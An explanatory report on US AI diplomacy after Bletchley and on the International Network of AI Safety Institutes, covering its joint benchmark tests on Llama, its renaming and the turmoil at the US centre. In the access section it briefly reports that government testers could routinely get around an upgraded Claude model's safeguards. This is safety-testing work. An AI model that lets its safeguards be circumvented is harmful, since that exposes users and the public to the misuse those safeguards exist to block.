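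It is hard to tell how much Harris influenced the summit. The Declaration's opening paragraphs cover bias, fairness and privacy, but governments published it on the day she spoke, so her speech can hardly have shaped the wording. American negotiators may have pressed for those topics earlier. At Bletchley, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted to tackle present harms and frontier risks together. Harris told reporters that part of the American role had been to "require" some appreciation of the full range of risks, according to *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023). She returned to the argument in March 2024, in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*.

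Harris also differed from Sunak over legislation. She said that, without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. Sunak had warned against rushing to regulate AI before governments understood it.

This complicates Fick's claim that Britain was leaning strongly towards the American model. Sunak's caution was close to Fick's own view, but Harris wanted Congress to pass laws "swiftly". Britain had also announced its own AI safety institute before Raimondo announced the American one, so it was not simply following the United States.

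### The declaration on military AI

One of Harris's announcements in London did come from Blinken's department. She said 30 countries had joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, though the White House listed 31. The United States had issued the declaration in February 2023, and the State Department led the effort to win support for it. Most of the countries that joined were European, and neither China nor Russia was among them.

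Countries that endorse the declaration accept norms for military AI. They are to comply with international humanitarian law, train personnel properly, build in safeguards, and put systems through rigorous testing and legal review. Fick told Senator Bob Menendez that a "human in the loop" for lethal systems was one of the declaration's founding principles, but the White House did not include such a rule in its summary of the norms. Menendez also asked how anyone would enforce an agreement on military AI if a country such as China signed one. Fick called this "exactly the right" question and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

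The Bletchley summit contributed little to this work. According to the British summary, military AI was not the main subject on either day. But military AI was the part of that week's diplomacy that Blinken later mentioned, when he told the RSA audience that 55 countries had endorsed the military declaration, 24 more than the White House had listed six months earlier.

The State Department's one other task from Harris's trip was to work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries that promotes human rights on the internet, on a pledge about how governments develop, buy and use AI.

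### From Seoul to Geneva

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley joined the Seoul leaders' declaration (reproduced in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). This group, which included the United States but not China, had replaced the larger one at leaders' level. An annex on cooperation in safety science led to the International Network.

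The third summit took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Blinken left office, and the Trump administration refused to sign its declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain did not sign either, but China did, little more than a year after Cardin had asked why the United States and China had signed the same text.

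The hosts of later summits dropped "safety" from the title. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in 2026. Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in 2027.

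## The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Seoul leaders' declaration, ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May 2024 to coordinate their research on AI safety. Raimondo announced the same day that the United States would help launch a network of AI safety institutes. The US institute already had partnerships with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore and with the EU's AI Office, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, and the network grew out of these partnerships.

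On 18 September, Raimondo and Blinken announced that their departments would jointly host the first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) noted that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but that Kenya filled the last place. Blinken had said in his RSA speech that the developing world "must have a seat at the table", and Kenya was the only African member.

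China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not in the network. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* reported that Raimondo was still working out which other scientists might attend, and that she thought every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, took a harder line in a recorded message to the meeting, saying the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that seemed to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, TIME reported. Network members could test a Chinese model if its developer published it, but had no agreed way to compare methods with Beijing.

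### Commerce and State

The Commerce Department did the technical work through the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute became the network's first chair and helped run its first joint test. It also led a new US taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which included experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, but not from the State Department.

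The State Department's role is much less clear. It co-hosted the meeting with the Commerce Department, and the two planned to invite outside experts together. State's diplomats presumably helped bring in the other governments. But the departments' joint fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, describes no task that State carried out alone. TIME quoted Raimondo, Schumer and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from the meeting, but nobody from State, and there is no sign that Blinken attended.

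The clearest contribution from the foreign policy side was $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a separate agency that took foreign policy guidance from Blinken. The money was for safe and responsible AI in the developing countries where USAID worked, including some research on AI-generated content. The Trump administration closed USAID before the fiscal year ended, so the agency may not have spent all of it.

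Blinken's only known statement about the network is two sentences in the September announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). He called international collaboration on AI safety critical to solving the world's greatest challenges and described the network as "a cornerstone of this effort". At RSA, two weeks before Raimondo's announcement in Seoul, he said he hoped the US institute's work would "inform rules, standards, and testing" to benefit people around the world. Both remarks suggest that he supported the project, but Raimondo announced it, explained it to reporters and ran the department that did the work.

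### What the members agreed

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results
- **Testing:** developing common best practices, possibly through joint tests
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test
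- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries at every level of development

The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and wrote "we plan" where a treaty would use "shall". A government could therefore join without promising to test any particular model or share any result.

They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Multistakeholder" means that people outside government and the AI companies take part, and "iterative" means that assessors repeat the work as systems change. These principles are sensible, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable, so two institutes could follow all six and still disagree about whether a company should release a model.

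Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video). The members were particularly worried about child sexual abuse material, sexual images of people who had not consented, fraud and impersonation. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years, but the total seems to count only the first year. Australia promised about $1.4 million a year and the Knight Foundation $3 million. The Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists support, promised smaller amounts.

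### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tested a model together in October and November 2024, with advice from the other members. They ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had made openly available. GSM8K consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages.

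The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores for the first two:

| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

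The maths result is more surprising, because the teams had tried to use the same method. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. Their first scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. If a limit cuts the model off, or the software fails to recognise a correct answer, the model gets a lower score without being any worse at maths. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

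The teams deliberately used different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The Americans spent extra time improving theirs and got an F1 score more than nine points above that of the British, who used simple ones. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives), using the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

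Neither team was wrong, since a simple prompt may show how a model performs for a casual user, while a carefully engineered one gives a better idea of what it can do. Engineered prompts matter more when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker would work on the prompts too. But the choice of prompt could decide a regulatory case. If governments had set a limit at a score of 80, the same model would have exceeded it in the US test but not in the British one.

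Only the American team ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Part of that gap may come from the test, because the team gave the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in another language. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests. This is a practical reason for the network to have a broad membership, which includes Kenya, where Swahili is an official language.

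The exercise used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, which do not measure dangerous capabilities. The members acknowledged that both were probably too easy to show differences between good models, and said they wanted to learn about joint testing. That seems fair, because if three expert teams can get different scores on school maths, governments should be careful about comparing each other's results on bioweapons or hacking.

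### Powers, access and money

Raimondo told the San Francisco meeting, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." Neither her institute nor the network could stop a company from releasing one. Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful systems to share the results of their own safety tests with the government, but they could choose whether to let the institute test their models. Raimondo had said in September that the country probably needed to "move beyond a voluntary system" and that Congress should act. Amodei also supported mandatory testing at the meeting, though he wanted governments to be careful in how they imposed it.

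The network's defenders could reply that it was too early for binding international rules. The Atlantic Council pointed out that experts had not agreed on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, or on what counts as red-teaming. Enforceable rules would be hard to write without those definitions. Members can also use common methods in their own laws later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires reproducible evaluations, which the three institutes were practising.

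Access is a more serious weakness. The joint test needed no company's permission because Llama was open, but many of the most capable models were not. OpenAI had given the American and British institutes early access to o1. The same two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Voluntary access can thus produce findings unfavorable to a company. But a company could refuse access the next time, and the other eight members depended on what the American and British governments chose to share. A week after the meeting, Hersey (2024) wrote in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that Britain already seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to provide their models.

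The members' resources were also unequal. By 2026 the American centre received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, even though most of the leading AI companies were American. Free testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, helps smaller institutes, but they still need money for specialists and computing time. The French institute later suggested that evaluators with little money should work out which decision a test would inform and start with a cheap version of the test.

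Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting, after promising to undo Biden's executive order. The US institute had grown out of that order and could be at risk without it, MeriTalk reported, while members of Congress were trying to establish the institute in law. LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, saw this as a reason to use the time left, because the outgoing administration's actions would partly shape the next one's approach. He was at least partly right, since the institute and the network both survived under different names, even though Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

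### The network without "safety" in its name

The network published its second joint test on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. It followed up on the language problem by examining how well models obeyed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led a third exercise, published that July, on AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The listed participants in these two exercises included every member of the network except the United States.

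In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

CAISI hosted the network in San Diego that December. The members adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed. British ministers and officials attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The old name would also have been awkward to keep because both founding institutes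 had dropped "safety" from their own names.

American officials now gave different reasons for belonging to the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), they said CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". They also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. Blinken and Raimondo had also wanted American ideas to spread abroad, but they presented the network as a way to make AI safer.

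The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on a draft by NIST, so American work still shaped the network's methods. To deal with the problem from the first joint test, the members advised evaluators in the International Network's *Best Practice* (2026) to always score answers the same way, but to adapt the prompts to each model when measuring what it can do.

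The guidance is for independent evaluators, especially those who help businesses and governments decide whether to adopt AI. It covers automated tests that others have designed. The members left out red-teaming, agents, how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. They also left out how to interpret results, which they had named in 2024 as an example of the guidance they hoped to develop. They planned to work on agents next.

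The administration hired a director for the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems.

The centre then received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that in November the centre still had no permanent head and that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House or the industry might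 influence its findings. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money.

The United States was still a member of the network when the Seoul guidance came out, and its centre, CAISSI, was still working. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. This was one of the subjects the network had left out of its July guidance.
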